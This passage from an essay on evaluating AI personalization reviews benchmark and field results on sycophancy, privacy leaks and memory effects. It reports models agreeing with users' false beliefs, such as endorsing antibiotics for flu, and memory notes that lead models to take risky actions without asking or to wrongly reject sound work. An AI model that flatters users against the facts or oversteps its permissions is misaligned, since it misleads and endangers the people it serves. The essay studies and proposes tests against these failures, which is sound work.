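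Both repairs are relevance rules, so they would let through Mara's belief about antibiotics when she asks about flu. Wang and colleagues tried a similar step, asking models to consider, before answering, whether the profile was necessary. In Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 51.7 to 96.5 out of 100, but the score for avoiding sycophancy rose only from 24.1 to 56.0. Without any user information, the sycophancy score had been 99.8. A separate step might do better if the model also checked whether each belief was true, but neither study tested that.

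The third suite, *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), has the most realistic histories. It builds 200 users from more than a million real social-media events, which an earlier project had pooled so that no user matched a real person. It tests eight set-ups of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five of the tasks measure restraint. The assistant has to answer a general question without forcing in the user's interests, keep a sensitive life event out of an unrelated answer, hold back personal details when using them would be awkward, and avoid returning too often to one interest in a feed or in a chat.

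On the three tasks that don't involve repetition, GPT-5.5 scored 75.4% when it read the user's full history and 71.0% when it read its own summary of that history. Gemini scored higher with the summary, at 69.9% compared with 57.0%, and it leaked private information in 6.5% of its answers about sensitive events, compared with 36.6% with the full history. So a memory design that improves restraint in one model may weaken it in another, and a developer has to repeat the tests after changing models.

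Jiang and colleagues list sycophancy as a form of over-personalization, but none of the five tasks measures it. An assistant could therefore pass all five and still tell Mara to ask her doctor for antibiotics.

### Notes from harmless sessions

An assistant can also cross the limit because of a request that was perfectly reasonable when the user made it. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had agents take part in a harmless session, write a note about it, and read the note at the start of a new session where it no longer fitted. They tested five Claude models and GPT-5.6. These are some of the larger effects:

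| Earlier session | Later behaviour | Model | Without the note | With the note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User says there is no need to confirm a minor coding chore | Takes a risky action in everyday life without asking | Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 79% |
| User describes a painful event and asks for kindness | Prefers the user's poem when it is the weaker of two | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| User complains that soft feedback let errors through | Finds flaws in a sound argument | Opus 4.7 | About 1% | 60% |

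The second row could describe Mara. She asks for kindness after a bad evening, the assistant gives it, and a note records her request as a permanent rule. A month later, the rule affects a review of her short story. The third row shows why the reverse check is necessary. A user who asks for rigour may get an assistant that rejects good work, and a test limited to false claims would count that assistant as an improvement.

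Testing what the assistant does with the notes is a better check than reading them. In the coding experiment, notes that seemed narrow led to unsafe actions in 79% of cases, compared with 86% for notes that gave the broadest permission. GPT-5.6 wrote standing rules in only 15% of its notes about those chores, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models. Yet a note about kindness still raised GPT-5.6's preference for the user's weaker poem from 65% to 93%.

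Liang and colleagues tested mostly one family of models and scripted the earlier sessions, so the rates may not hold for ordinary use. But the design is worth copying. A developer can run the three-profile check with notes the assistant wrote itself, which would test how it writes and reads memory together.

### Who should judge the answers

Whether an answer is judged inappropriate can depend on what information the judge has about the user. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested seven assistants on 1,000 requests based on the logs of a Chinese AI service. Each assistant answered with and without a short profile of the user, and a judge model trained on real users' choices compared the two answers. The judge preferred the unpersonalized answer in 62.5% of comparisons when it was not given the profile and in 54.8% when it was.

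As in the three-profile check, the researchers also gave the judge a scrambled profile, and this removed 57% of that 7.7-point difference. About 4.4 points therefore depended on the judge having the right profile, and the other 3.3 appeared even with the wrong one.

A judge without the user's profile will underrate some good personalization. General-purpose AI judges without profiles picked the answer that the real user had preferred in only 55% to 65% of pairs, compared with 83% for human annotators. Adding the profile helped mainly where the answers differed in style, which shows that a judge needs to know the user to assess tone. The results provide little evidence about how to assess truth, because the profiles contained no beliefs, only traits such as age, region, education and how often the person gave feedback.

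I think the judge should not see the user's profile when scoring truthfulness. Whether antibiotics cure the flu doesn't depend on who is asking, and a judge who has read that Mara believes they do may treat agreement with her as a good fit. A developer could use two judges, one with the profile to score tone and format, and one without it to score factual accuracy and undeserved praise.

Tests of personalized judges don't solve this problem. In Ma, Gao and colleagues' *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models picked the answer that met a user's own criteria at most 75.94% of the time. Higher accuracy would help with style, but not with flattery that the user wants.

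If the judge's mistakes don't depend on the profile, they shrink the gaps between rates but don't create gaps where none exist. Suppose the judge is right about 92% of both good and bad answers. The true rates of 20%, 24% and 27% would then come out as 24.8%, 28.2% and 30.7%, and the 3-point gap between the last two would shrink to 2.5. Mistakes that do depend on the profile can create a gap, which is another reason to hide the profile from the judge of facts.

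### Comparison with a generic answer

Many questions have no settled answer for a judge to check against, so Wang and colleagues use the model's own generic answer as the standard. They tested 13 models with no user information, with a profile, with retrieved memories and with both. To measure sycophancy, the judge scored how far each answer had moved from the generic one towards the user's preferences. On a scale where 100 means no movement, GPT-5.4 scored 76.2 without a profile and 10.3 with one. Eleven of the 13 models lost more than half their score when given a profile.

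This method works on contested political questions, where a judge should not have to decide who is right. But a careless judge could wrongly mark down an assistant that accommodates Mara's belief without endorsing it, because it also moves towards her.

The generic answer may also be sycophantic. Without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with the user in 67.5% of forum disputes where voters had blamed the user. Adding a profile raised the rate further, but comparing the personalized answer with the generic one would detect only the increase. Where the facts are settled, it is better to check the answer against them.

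The researchers report that people agreed with the AI judge's sycophancy scores 84.8% of the time. These annotators saw the judge's score and reasons and decided whether they were sound. People who score the answers themselves, without seeing the judge's reasons, might agree with it less often.

### Checks in real use

Test suites cover only the situations that researchers thought of, so developers also need to examine real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, limited the sample to unique users, and used an automatic classifier to find about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another automatic grader assessed sycophancy by whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly.

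The grader marked 9% of these conversations as sycophantic, but the rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Anthropic focused on relationships because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so by my calculation they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

The figure for spirituality is harder to interpret because a grader looking for pushback might count an answer given from within the user's faith as flattery. The published percentages don't show how often this happened.

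User pressure was part of the problem. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of other conversations, and people pushed back most often about relationships. The researchers therefore wrote artificial scenarios about relationships, based on the ways people apply pressure, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. In training, Claude wrote two answers to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution.

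To test the result, the researchers took real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. They had new models continue these conversations as if the earlier replies were their own. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and the rate also fell in other areas of guidance.

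The improvement is encouraging, but Anthropic acknowledges that it can't attribute the gain to the new training data, because many other things changed between the models. Choosing conversations where older models had failed may also have favoured the new one somewhat. The study did not compare conversations with and without memory, so the 9% includes sycophancy unrelated to personalization. With users' permission, a company could rerun a sample of conversations twice, once with memory switched off and once with another user's memory in its place.

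### What short tests miss

Synthetic users are convenient because researchers can control what each one believes, but they may not react as people do. Hong and colleagues built simulated users who rated the assistant on four scales throughout a conversation. With one underlying model, all four ratings stayed the same after the first turn in 82% of longer conversations. Researchers could not use such ratings to detect when an assistant starts to flatter or annoy a user. Giving the simulators examples of real users' messages made them sound more like real people, but did not consistently make their reactions, including likes and dislikes, more realistic.

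Single-question tests are also too easy, judging by Claude's higher rate under pressure and the logs of delusional users. The three-profile check should therefore continue for several turns. The simulated Mara could object that antibiotics worked for her last year, then that her mother is a nurse, and the developer could record when the assistant gives in. The reverse check should also run for several turns, with a user who calmly defends a true claim.

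Some harm doesn't appear in any single conversation. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, people tired of the warmer models but also became sadder to lose them, which no judge could have seen from a first-day transcript.

To detect this, a developer would have to randomly assign consenting users to versions with and without the limit, then follow them for weeks and ask about their sleep, their friendships and whether they are glad of the habit. The study would need a manageable number of people. With roughly 750 in each group, an effect as large as the one Kirk and colleagues found for warmer models on signs of dependency would reach twice its standard error. Anthropic proposes interviewing people after Claude has given them guidance, which would help establish what they did with it. But unless people were randomly assigned, interviews could not establish what they would have done without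 the guidance.
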